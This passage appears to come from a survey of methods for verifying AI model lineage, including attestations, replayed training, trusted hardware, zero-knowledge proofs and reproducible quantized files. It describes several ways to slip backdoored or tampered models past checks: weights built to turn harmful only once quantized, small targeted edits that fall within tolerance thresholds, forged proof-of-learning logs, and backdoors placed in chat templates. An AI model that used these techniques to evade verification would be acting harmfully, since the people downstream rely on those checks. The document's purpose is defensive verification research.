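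Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that TAIBOM's guarantees depend on honest data providers and signing authorities. They leave to future work the question of how to withdraw an attestation when a component turns out to be compromised. This is a serious gap because if a dataset turned out to be poisoned, the signatures on every model trained on it would remain valid, and a verifier would need some other way to learn about the poisoning.

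*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) extends the chain to individual answers. The chain has up to five records, covering the training data, the weights, an optional quantized copy, the deployment and the output. Each record includes the hash of the one before, so a verifier can start from an answer and work back to the training data.

The developer hashes every training document and combines the hashes in a tree like the one in Sigstore's log. The developer can then prove that a given document belongs to the set without revealing the rest. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, such a proof would need about 24 hashes. The developer can't use the tree to prove that a document was absent from training, because they could have trained on it and left it out of the tree.

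Once the model is in use, the company running it signs each answer together with hashes of the user's prompt and the deployed weights. If Marlowe had done this, its customer could have shown that Marlowe's system gave those instructions, and could have shown which model file Marlowe said it was running.

The record for the weights links to the record for the data by including its hash. This shows that whoever wrote the weights record had the data record, but not that the training run used that data. Other entries, such as `"all_licensed": true`, rest only on the issuer's word. The developer's signatures also depend on a single root key, and Sharif notes that anyone who compromised it could forge the entire chain.

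Sharif, who works for the London company CyberSecAI, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, on 31 March 2026. It was an individual draft, which doesn't imply IETF endorsement. The draft was meant to become a standard but expired on 2 October 2026, apparently without a newer version, so it currently has no official standing.

### Valid signatures on misleading or false claims

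An attack on ordinary software in May 2026 shows how misleading a valid attestation can be. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript tools. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

The malicious TanStack files came with valid attestations that identified the correct code repository, build service and release procedure. The attackers had run their own code inside that procedure and stolen its temporary login. The attestations were accurate according to SLSA, since the build service correctly recorded where the release came from. But they misled users, who would naturally assume that the files contained what TanStack's developers intended.

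Some reports stated that the packages had reached SLSA level 3. The SLSA project disputes this and argues that a platform with level 3 isolation would have prevented the attack. The project is defending its own specification, but the published requirements forbid the weaknesses that the attackers used.

A rule that accepted only files from the expected build service would not have helped, because these files came from that service. A simple alarm might have helped, because both release runs failed, yet new packages appeared while they were running. SLSA estimates that monitoring for this would have caught the attack within minutes.

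Moving to level 3 means trusting the platform instead of each developer and, on GitHub, also trusting whoever controls the shared release procedure. In SLSA's words, the root of trust "moves rather than disappears". SLSA also suggests having a trusted verifier check all of a package's attestations and publish one signed summary for everyone else. This saves a lot of work but likewise moves the root of trust, since users then depend on the verifier.

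Attackers had to break into TanStack's release process, but a dishonest developer can simply sign a false statement. For example, Aldermoor could attest that it trained Heron on dataset A when it used dataset B.

| Scheme | Would a check reveal that Aldermoor used B? | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor's own signed claim | No | Aldermoor |
| TAIBOM | No, if the claim was false when signed | Data providers and signers |
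| Sharif's chain | No, if the records agree with one another | Aldermoor |
| SLSA level 2 | Perhaps, if the platform recorded the dataset | The platform and Aldermoor |
| SLSA level 3 | Perhaps, and Aldermoor would find it harder to interfere | The platform |
| AIBoMGen | Yes, if the verifier knows A's hash | The platform |

Only a record made by someone other than Aldermoor could expose the substitution. If Aldermoor did use dataset A but falsely described it as fully licensed, none of the schemes would reveal the error, because all the hashes would be correct. Someone would have to examine the data. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating a signed record as proof of more than its format can establish.

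A signed falsehood does at least leave evidence, which would matter if a former employee or a lawsuit later revealed what Aldermoor had used.

Running a model is enough to test its claimed refusal rate, but not to check a claim about how it was trained. For ordinary programs, SLSA recommends that a second party rebuild from the same source on separate machines and compare the results. This can expose a false record without relying on the original platform, but only if repeating the build correctly produces the same bytes. Large training runs rarely produce the same bytes when repeated, and repeating one could cost as much as the original.

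## Evidence about training runs that cannot be repeated

Verifiers can rarely repeat a large training run, so researchers have looked for evidence that is easier to check. A developer can log the run so that others can repeat parts of it, train on hardware that signs a statement about what it did, or supply a mathematical proof.

### Why a verifier can't simply retrain

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that checked models this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Aldermoor may also refuse to hand over its training data because the data is valuable, private or legally risky to disclose.

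Even a verifier with the data and the money to repeat a training run would probably end up with different weights. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of adding 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.1628 in a 16-bit format. The total is 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another.

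A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of small processing units, and different GPU models split it differently. Delays in fetching numbers from memory can also change the order in which they are added. Fixing the random seed and using deterministic settings can make a run repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across types. The differences start tiny and grow because each training step begins with the weights from the previous one. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on different GPUs could be about equally accurate overall but give quite different answers to individual questions.

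Comparing hashes would therefore make even an honest developer look dishonest.

### Proof-of-Learning and its tolerance

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking a run in pieces. They wanted to help developers prove ownership of stolen models and to check training that a customer had outsourced. The procedure works like this:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps. It also logs the settings, which examples went into each step, and hashes of those examples.
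2. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier picks a segment, loads the weights saved at its start and repeats the k steps.
4. The verifier compares the result with the weights that the developer saved at the end of the segment.

The segment passes if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ is the verifier's result, W is the logged set of weights and d is a measure of the distance between them. The tolerance δ has to be larger than the differences that honest hardware produces, but much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately. To save effort, the verifier replays only the few largest changes in each epoch, on the theory that a fake log will contain sudden jumps.

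The log takes up a lot of space because each checkpoint is a full copy of the model. Each copy of Heron is 16 gigabytes, so 500 checkpoints would need 8 terabytes.

A developer with private data can publish only the hashes and reveal examples when the verifier asks for them. The share of the dataset that the verifier can then expect to see is

1 − (1 − q)^E

where q is the share of each epoch that the verifier replays and E is the number of epochs. If the verifier replays 5% of each of ten epochs, it will see about 40% of the data. The disclosure is much smaller for a language model that reads most of its data only once.

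Jia and colleagues also require the log for a fine-tuned model to begin with the parent's weights and come with the parent's own proof. Without this rule, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that its starting weights were a lucky random draw. A verifier could use the same rule to establish lineage, although small error rates add up along the chain. If an honest proof passes 98% of the time, a chain of five passes about 90% of the time.

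The scheme's security rested on the claim that forging a log would take at least as much computing as training the model, but this soon proved false. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Congyu Fang and all seven of the original researchers showed that forgeries could pass the check using a fraction of the computing that earlier attacks needed.

The tolerance, δ, was one of the main weaknesses. Nobody has a precise model of how much honest runs differ, so nobody can set δ to accept every honest segment and reject every false one. A forger can therefore submit false segments that fall within the tolerance. The rule about replaying the largest changes was another weakness, because a forger who knows the rule can influence which segments the verifier checks. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding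 of how deep learning works.

### Tying a training log to its data

Choi and colleagues addressed the more ambitious question of which data produced a given set of weights. Someone forging an ownership claim wants to save computing, but a developer hiding its data might be willing to use more computing than the training itself required. Their method, proof-of-training-data, still uses the checkpoints and the partial replay, and adds two checks.

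The first makes it hard to invent a dataset after the fact. The developer hashes every example, d₁ to dₙ, and combines the hashes into a seed:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is the hash function and r is a number the developer chooses, which lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later changes one character in one example, the seed changes, and the new order looks nothing like the original.

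The second check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 2.9 on the example, the score is 0.3. The score tends to be highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, and then it fades. A verifier can calculate it for a small sample of the data and see whether the peaks appear where the log says they should.

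The tests used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks used about 1.3% as much computing as the training. They worked well for detecting when developers claimed to have used data that they had skipped.

They were much worse at spotting extra data, since a verifier can't calculate the score for an example it doesn't know about. Replaying the affected segment would reveal the addition, and a large addition causes an unusual change in the weights. Both checks would probably miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor. This limitation is serious because a small amount of data can change how a model behaves.

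The method also requires the verifier to see the data, the weights and the code. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own data during training and nobody can hash that data in advance. Developers of current language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training.

### Exact replay with shared rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues tried to eliminate the tolerance. In their scheme, the developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result of each operation to 32 bits. This removes most of the differences between GPUs, because they first appear in the last few digits. Rounding fails to remove a difference when two nearly equal values fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, to one decimal place, 0.2499 rounds to 0.2 and 0.2501 rounds to 0.3.

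The developer logs which way it rounded values, and the auditor copies the logged direction wherever a value lies close to a rounding boundary. Both then get exactly the same weights and can compare hashes.

Each party arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a tree like the one in Sigstore's log. If the roots differ, the parties search down their trees for the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand checkpoints. A judge can then find out who is wrong by repeating only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint.

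The scheme gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The rounding log is a bigger problem. For GPT-2 it took up 18 megabytes per training step even after compression, and each step covered only 512 tokens. At that rate, the log for Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which used 8.8 billion tokens, would take up about 300 terabytes. The auditor used only about 21 of the roughly 92 million decisions logged in each step, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will need.

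The auditor also has to repeat the entire run. Exact replay solves the problem of arithmetic but is still expensive, so it suits a customer who already suspects a supplier and is willing to pay for an audit. Srivastava and colleagues left training runs across many machines to future work, and nearly all large language models are trained this way.

### Replay methods from 2026

More recent work tries to fix the weaknesses of partial replay. *SciCheck* (2026) aims to prevent the developer from predicting which segments will be checked. The developer first commits to its checkpoints by publishing a hash, and the verifier then picks segments using a random number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers outsourced fine-tuning, uses measurements from the run to decide which parts to check.

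*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test that Fang and colleagues broke. It compares gradients, the values the training software uses to change each weight, instead of the weights, because standard parts of training can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. A single distance can also hide a large deviation that affects only a few weights, so Su and colleagues look at the whole spread of differences. They measured this spread in honest runs on ten GPUs and reject anything outside it.

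With the training settings fixed, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. It caught every attack in the tests, including one designed by someone who knew the rules. Proof-of-Learning and proof-of-training-data each missed that attack in at least one setting. For the Qwen3 language model, the scheme increased computation by 14.3%.

These results are much better than those of the earlier methods, but the boundary still comes from measurement rather than proof. The scheme also covers only deviations visible in the gradients.

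Unusually, OVIG includes a penalty. The company doing the training pays a deposit, which it loses if a committee of auditors finds a deviation. The customer has to trust that most of the committee is honest. A deposit can deter even a pseudonymous supplier, but only if a customer can insist on one. Quietfox published Heron-Free at no charge, so it had no customer who could require a deposit.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests the approach on larger models. Its software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data. While training continues, the software repeats about 1% of the updates and checks them against the record. Anyone can later check the resulting certificate without a GPU. In tests on models with up to 2.02 billion weights, split across two GPUs, training with the software took at most 1.19 times as long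 and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without it.

Checking 1% of updates works well against widespread cheating. If a developer falsifies n updates, the chance that the software repeats at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of detection is 1% for a single update, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of harmful amounts of extra data, but they spread that data evenly through the run. A developer who put it all into a few updates would have a better chance of avoiding detection.

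If the training data is open, a verifier can use the certificate to check whether a particular text was in it. If only the weights are open, a verifier can still use the certificate to check for undeclared data, such as questions from a test on which the model later scored well.

All this depends on a program that runs on the developer's own computer and signs the record. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the developer can't extract its secrets or change what it does. They acknowledge that this is an engineering assumption, and it is a demanding one because the developer controls the machine and may want to cheat. Their formal security argument relies on a stronger cryptographic component, which the fast version leaves out.

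### Hardware that signs for the run

A trusted execution environment (TEE) moves the same job into the processor. It isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and signs a statement about what the program did. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use Intel's version to produce signed entries for model cards. For a training run, the steps are:

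1. The processor loads the training program into protected memory and hashes it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The program hashes the dataset and the settings as it reads them, so nobody can swap a file between the check and its use.
3. It trains the model and hashes the result.
4. The processor signs the measurement together with the other hashes, using a key that should never leave the hardware.
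5. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer, then checks that the measurement belongs to a program it trusts.

In the last step, a person has to read the program and certify that it does what it should, because the measurement only identifies the program. Duddu and colleagues note that a developer's attestation to using a privacy-preserving training method confirms that the method ran, but not that it was implemented correctly.

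Hashing and signing added 0.32% to the training time of the smallest model, which had about 12,000 weights and trained in 11 seconds, and 0.01% or less for models that took hours. However, the runs with and without hashing and signing both took place in the same TEE, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the TEE itself. The tests also used an ordinary processor, which is too slow to be practical for training a language model. It took almost 11 hours to train an image classifier with 14.7 million weights on fewer than 12,000 small pictures.

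Laminator can sign test results too. The protected program runs a model on a test set and signs the score along with hashes of the model and the test set. The examples in the paper are accuracy, fairness and robustness, but Duddu and colleagues say the method works for any property that a program can measure. Aldermoor could therefore have obtained a signed refusal rate for Heron, and Marlowe would not have had to take Aldermoor's word for the 97%.

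*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends the idea to every step from preparing the data to deploying the model. Each step runs in a TEE and produces a signed statement. Hashes link each statement to the earlier ones, as in Sharif's chain. *Atlas* stores the records in a public log based on Sigstore's.

In tests the paper describes as preliminary, the added training time stayed below 8% for fine-tuning BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results. The paper also cites an earlier system that fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in a trusted execution environment (TEE) with less than 10% overhead.

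Large models train on GPUs, and Spoczynski and colleagues list limited support for GPU attestation as a difficulty. NVIDIA's H100 can work as part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), and Duddu and colleagues planned to support it. Neither paper measures a large training run on such hardware.

The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. Atlas excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which an intruder learns secrets from signs such as timing. This is reasonable if Aldermoor rents computers from a cloud company and wants protection from the company's staff, but less reasonable if a regulator suspects Aldermoor and Aldermoor owns the machines, because it then has physical access to them. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a customer loses all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

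### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. To prove a training run, the developer first publishes commitments to the data, the starting weights and the final weights. A commitment, much like a hash, fixes a value without disclosing it. The developer then proves that running a given training procedure on the committed data and starting weights produces the committed final weights.

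To prove how a model was trained, the developer has to turn the training into equations. These proofs work with whole numbers, so software first scales up the weights and rounds them. With a scale of 10,000, a weight of 0.5 becomes 5,000, and a change of −0.0005 becomes −5. The proof then has to show that 5,000 − 5 = 4,995 and that −5 was the right change. The second part is harder because it has to cover the model's prediction, its error and the effect of every weight on the error, for every example in every step.

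*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which many companies also consider a trade secret.

Early proofs covered very simple models. According to Duddu and colleagues, a 2023 system took 72 seconds for one pass over about 260,000 records with logistic regression, a statistical method far simpler than a neural network. The first system for deep learning was *zkDL* (2023). It took less than a second per update, according to Liu and Sharma, for a network with 10 million weights, which is 1/800 the size of Heron.

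Kaizen (2024) combines the proofs of many training steps into one small proof, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put its proving time at about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier. At that speed, proving all 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 training run would take more than six months, and it would probably take longer because GPT-2 is a much larger network than the classifier.

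Since 2025, researchers have concentrated on adapters, because a proof has to cover far fewer changing numbers. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents the first zero-knowledge proof for LoRA, a common kind of adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds rules about the training data, such as a limit on how much may come from one source. The verifier learns that the developer followed the rules and sees hashes of the model before and after fine-tuning, but doesn't see the training examples. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the natural place to start.

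This could be useful for tracing derivatives. Someone who modifies a model could prove that an adapter came from a particular parent model and dataset without publishing the dataset.

Liang and colleagues prove a finished model's test scores instead of its training, which would take more computation to prove. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how the model scores on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

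The system doesn't establish which data the developer used, or even that the developer carried out the training, although the system's name stands for a proof of training. It is mainly useful for models whose developers keep the weights secret, and is of little use for Heron, which anyone can test directly.

### How the methods compare

| Evidence | What the verifier has to trust | What the developer has to reveal | Reported cost | Does it rule out other data? |
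|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | That δ leaves no useful room for forgery | Checkpoints and the replayed data | Storage for each checkpoint, plus replay | No |
| Proof-of-training-data | Statistical tests | Data, weights and code | 1.3% of training, plus replay | No, small additions escape |
| Exact replay | At least one honest auditor | Data, weights and code | 20–40% more time, plus a full repeat | Yes |
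| OVIG | Most of a committee | Data and checkpoints for disputed segments | 14.3% more computing | Only if the data visibly affects the gradients |
| Training Witnesses | A program on the developer's machine | A certificate and the starting weights | Up to 19% more time | Very likely, unless the additions are few |
| TEE | The manufacturer and whoever reviewed the program | Hashes and the program | Under 8% in early tests of Atlas | Yes, if the program reads only the listed files |
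| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The mathematics and the software | The training procedure | Up to minutes per step for small networks | Yes |

A "yes" in the table covers only the run from the starting weights to the final weights. If Aldermoor had started with a model it had already trained on something else, a perfect proof of the second run would not reveal the first. The verifier also needs either a proof for the starting weights or evidence that they were random. AIBoMGen, the platform that trains models and signs its own records, has the same gap.

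Keeping training data secret also limits what a developer can prove about it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that Aldermoor trained only on the dataset behind a certain commitment. But if the dataset stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether it includes a forbidden book or the test questions. To rule out a particular text, the developer would have to prove separately that it is absent, or let someone it trusts inspect the data.

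For a large laboratory, TEEs currently look like the most practical option, mainly because they add little to the cost and keep the data private. Partial replay, which has improved a lot in 2026, is a sensible alternative for those who don't want to rely on a chip manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust but are still far too slow to verify the training of a model like Heron from scratch.

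Most of these difficulties are smaller for a modifier, because fine-tuning uses far less data and computing power than the original training. If quietfox had published its dataset and script, Marlowe could have rented a GPU, repeated the fine-tuning from Heron's public weights and compared how the two models behaved. The weights would probably have differed slightly, but the missing refusals would have been obvious.

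## Checking that a converted model matches its source

Quantizing a model takes far less computing than training it, and small rounding differences don't build up over thousands of steps as they can in training. Outsiders can therefore often repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file, so conversion is probably the easiest link in a model's lineage for them to check.

The check matters because many people never run the files that a developer signed. They download a quantized copy, often made by someone else, in GGUF, the single-file format of the open-source program llama.cpp. Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, builds on llama.cpp. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet scan that found 155,423 publicly reachable Ollama installations.

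### Reproducible builds

Programmers faced the same problem earlier, since most users download a finished program, not its source code, and have to trust that one came from the other. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the finished files bit for bit. An outsider can then rebuild the program and compare hashes. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that if several independent parties do this, they can agree on a correct result and treat any other file as suspect.

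Making this work at scale took about a decade of engineering. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, are reproducible. Much of the work was removing details that vary without affecting the program, such as timestamps and file paths. The build environment can also affect the program itself. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* warns of hidden assumptions, such as optimizations that depend on the machine's processor type.

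### What determines the bytes of a quantized file

In slightly simplified notation, Liu and Tsai describe quantization as a function:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized file and T is the conversion. The inputs are:

- W, the full-precision weights
- θ, the recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor (one of the several hundred tables that make up the weights)
- C, the calibration data
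- M, the tokenizer, the metadata and the chat template, which formats a user's message for the model
- E, the environment, meaning the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it, the processor and the settings

The common GGUF formats divide the weights into small blocks. For each block, the conversion program stores one scale and a small whole number, or code, for every weight. Multiplying a code by the scale gives an approximation of the original weight. With a scale of 0.105, for example, the weights 0.31 and 0.52 are stored as the codes 3 and 5, which give 0.315 and 0.525. The program tries different scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error. If the publisher supplies an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text, errors in the more important weights count for more.

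In the invented Heron chain, smallbits made Q, the 4-bit copy. If smallbits had signed Q, the signature would have shown who published the file but not whether the conversion was faithful. A signature from quietfox on W wouldn't have helped either, because neither signature connects W to Q. To establish that connection, someone has to repeat the conversion from W and compare the result with Q.

### What 198 popular repositories recorded

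Liu and Tsai measured how often publishers disclose enough to check a converted model against its source. They examined one file from each of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that contained no weights. A verifier would need to find the source weights, any importance matrix, the version of the quantizing program and a description of the build environment.

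None of the 198 repositories provided all of this. The source weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148, or for 111 under a stricter rule that the repository itself must contain a full-precision file. The figure of 148 is too generous in some cases because it counts any public full-precision weights in the declared parent's repository, which for a fine-tuned model may be the weights from before the fine-tuning.

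No file's metadata recorded the environment, partly because GGUF has no standard field for it. No publisher could have passed on metadata alone, so Liu and Tsai also searched all 198 model cards. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the floating-point contraction setting, which mattered most.

The result of 0 out of 198 describes disclosure, not whether the files can be reproduced. A verifier can try guesses for the missing settings, and a match found this way is still convincing. Liu and Tsai know of at least three files among the 198 that a verifier could reproduce by guessing, but nobody has measured the total. Patodiya reproduced the weights of nine files from Ollama's official library, although the library's pages don't state how the files were made.

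A failed attempt to reproduce the published file is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Liu and Tsai's four honest rebuilds of one older model produced three different files, none identical to the published one. Without a record of the environment, a verifier can't tell whether a mismatch comes from tampering or from a different compiler.

### Rebuilding eight published files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. All four came from one uploader, bartowski, who discloses more than most by publishing the full-precision weights, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. The researchers compared only the tensors, because llama.cpp writes local file paths into the metadata.

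Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then supplied two details that the cards omit.

The first was the exact recipe. The cards give a short name such as "Q4_K_M", which corresponds to a standard mix of number formats, but bartowski used a different mix for the three newer models. A verifier can copy the actual formats from the header of each published file. Doing this made all 23 versions of the smallest model reproducible, up from none.

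The second was floating-point contraction, a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. Rounding the product to 5.61 first gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. When two scales for a block are almost equally good, a difference like this can change which one the program picks, which may change the codes in that block.

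With both details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86, the processor type in most PCs, and five matched on arm64, the type in recent Macs. Two of the arm64 mismatches were harmless, because the two processors store blocks of zeros as different bytes with the same value. The remaining file didn't match on either processor. It was made with an older llama.cpp release that compiles differently depending on the machine's processor, and none of the six configurations the researchers tried was the right one.

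In a separate test, Liu and Tsai converted one model with 1.5 billion weights on both types of processor. The default settings gave different files for three of the four formats they tried. With contraction turned off, all four matched. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. That result covers only one model and one format, but a file that anyone can verify seems well worth so small a loss in quality. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

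The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same weights and sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The differences were typically about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The publisher therefore has to provide the matrix itself, not just describe how to make it.

### Why a close match isn't enough

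A verifier could accept any file that differs from a rebuild by no more than honest conversions differ from one another. Proof-of-Learning took this approach to training, and forgers exploited the tolerance. Conversion checks have the same weakness. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could make about two million small edits to the 1.5-billion-weight model, just under 0.2% of the weights in the main format, without exceeding the variation between honest conversions in different environments.

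Random edits of that size would probably do little, so the researchers also tried a targeted edit, changing only the numbers that represent a single word, each by a tiny amount. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edit passed all three of their statistical tests, but an exact comparison would have caught it.

Another shortcut is to rebuild only a random sample of the file. Suppose the file has N units, someone has altered m of them, and the verifier checks k units at random. The chance of missing every altered unit is about

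(1 − m/N)^k

With 10 altered units among 10,000, each check has a 0.1% chance of hitting one. After 3,000 checks, the verifier has about a 95% chance of having found at least one (1 − 0.999^3000). A verifier who never checks the same unit twice needs 2,588 checks, which is still more than a quarter of the file. If only one unit is altered, the verifier has to check 9,500 of the 10,000 for the same confidence.

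For a real model, the natural unit to check is a group of 256 weights, and a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million of these groups. Finding at least one of 100 altered groups with 95% confidence takes roughly 810,000 checks. The verifier also needs the source weights for each group and must confirm they are genuine. If the developer published only a single hash of the source file, the verifier has to download the whole file anyway. Someone planting a backdoor would try to change as little as possible, so a full rebuild is better wherever it is feasible.

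### What an exact match leaves open

An exact match proves that the conversion was faithful to its source, but a malicious source will produce a malicious rebuild. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack on GGUF in which someone prepares full-precision weights that behave normally but become harmful once quantized. The person who quantizes them can be honest, and anyone who tests only the source model will find nothing wrong.

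A converted model may also match its source and still not work. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on 164 programming tasks and found seven that solved at most six. Patodiya rebuilt five of these from the original weights, and all five matched the published files tensor for tensor, so the files had not been corrupted. They were small models compressed very heavily without an importance matrix. Compressing Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with a matrix raised its score from zero to between 76 and 113 at three of the four compression levels where it had failed.

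The first version of Patodiya's study wrongly reported the Ollama files as defective conversions because it compared them with another publisher's copies, which, unlike Ollama's, were made with an importance matrix. A rebuild is a fair test only if it follows the same recipe. Matching the recipe's name may not be enough, because one of the five matched only after Patodiya set 32 tensors to a different format from the one llama.cpp now uses under that name.

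Rebuilding Heron-Free-4bit would at best have cleared smallbits, by showing that the missing refusals came from quietfox's model and not from the conversion. But quietfox deleted that model, so nobody could do the rebuild without a saved copy. Marlowe could still have quantized the original Heron in the same way and found that the result was very different from Heron-Free-4bit, which would have been a good reason to doubt the 97% refusal rate on the card.

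### What a conversion record would have to contain

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a record of the inputs. Their experiments and Patodiya's show why each entry is needed.

| Entry | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the source weights, and where to get them | The declared parent may not be the model that the publisher converted |
| Versions of the conversion and quantization programs | The same recipe name can mean different formats in different versions |
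| Number format of every tensor | The name "Q4_K_M" alone reproduced none of the newer files |
| The importance matrix and its hash | Nobody could recompute it exactly |
| Compiler, processor type and contraction setting | Default builds on two processors gave different files |
| Hashes of the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | Someone can plant a backdoor in the template without touching the weights |
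| Hash of the finished file | It ties the record to one file |
| Signature of whoever did the conversion | It ties the claim to a key or an account |

Most of this would fit on a page, and a program could fill in nearly all of it during the conversion. Patodiya also wants publishers to report how the file performed in a test.

Existing formats have room for such a record. The GGUF specification, *gguf.md*, allows new metadata fields that don't break older files, and SLSA's provenance format has general slots for dependencies and build settings. But Liu and Tsai found no signing or attestation standard that requires the importance matrix or a usable description of the environment. Sharif's IETF draft includes the hash of the quantizing program, which identifies the program but doesn't help someone on a different type of computer to build an equivalent one. (Liu and Tsai cite a second version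 of that draft, dated 26 August 2026, so the proposal did not lapse in October after all.)

In Liu and Tsai's plan, independent parties rebuild popular files and post signed results to a public log like Sigstore's, so Marlowe wouldn't have to rebuild anything itself. Somebody would have to pay for this work, and it would probably cover only the most popular files.

Where a rebuild fails, trusted hardware could attest to the conversion. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which a trusted execution environment quantizes the model, hashes the weights before and after, and publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes. This could suit formats produced on GPUs, which Liu and Tsai did not test, but the verifier again has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

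A developer can also avoid much of the problem by making the small copies itself. IBM's *gguf* contains the public, automated procedure that converts the company's Granite models, and it lists the llama.cpp build used to convert most of the recent ones. IBM also requires each converted model to run successfully in llama.cpp. This is not a full conversion record, but the company that trained the model is also responsible for the copy.

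### Whether merges can be checked the same way

A plain weighted-average merge should be as easy to check as a quantized file, because merging tools already work from a written recipe. In Arcee's *mergekit*, a widely used merging program, a short configuration file lists the parent models, the method, the proportions, the number format and the tokenizer. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) gives repeatable, shareable recipes as a reason for this design. A verifier with the recipe and the parent models can rerun the merge, but a conversion record would also need the parents' hashes, the program's version and the type of processor.

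Other merge methods require more detailed records. DARE, for instance, randomly discards some of the changes that separate each parent from their common base model, then scales up the rest. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) includes a DARE recipe that keeps 30% of one parent's changes but omits the random seed, the number needed to repeat the same random choices. A verifier using a different seed would make the opposite choice for about 42% of those changes (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The recipe also lists the other parent only as "SFT-v1", with no hash or address. Some other methods calculate the merge proportions from training data, so the record would have to include that data or the statistics derived from it.

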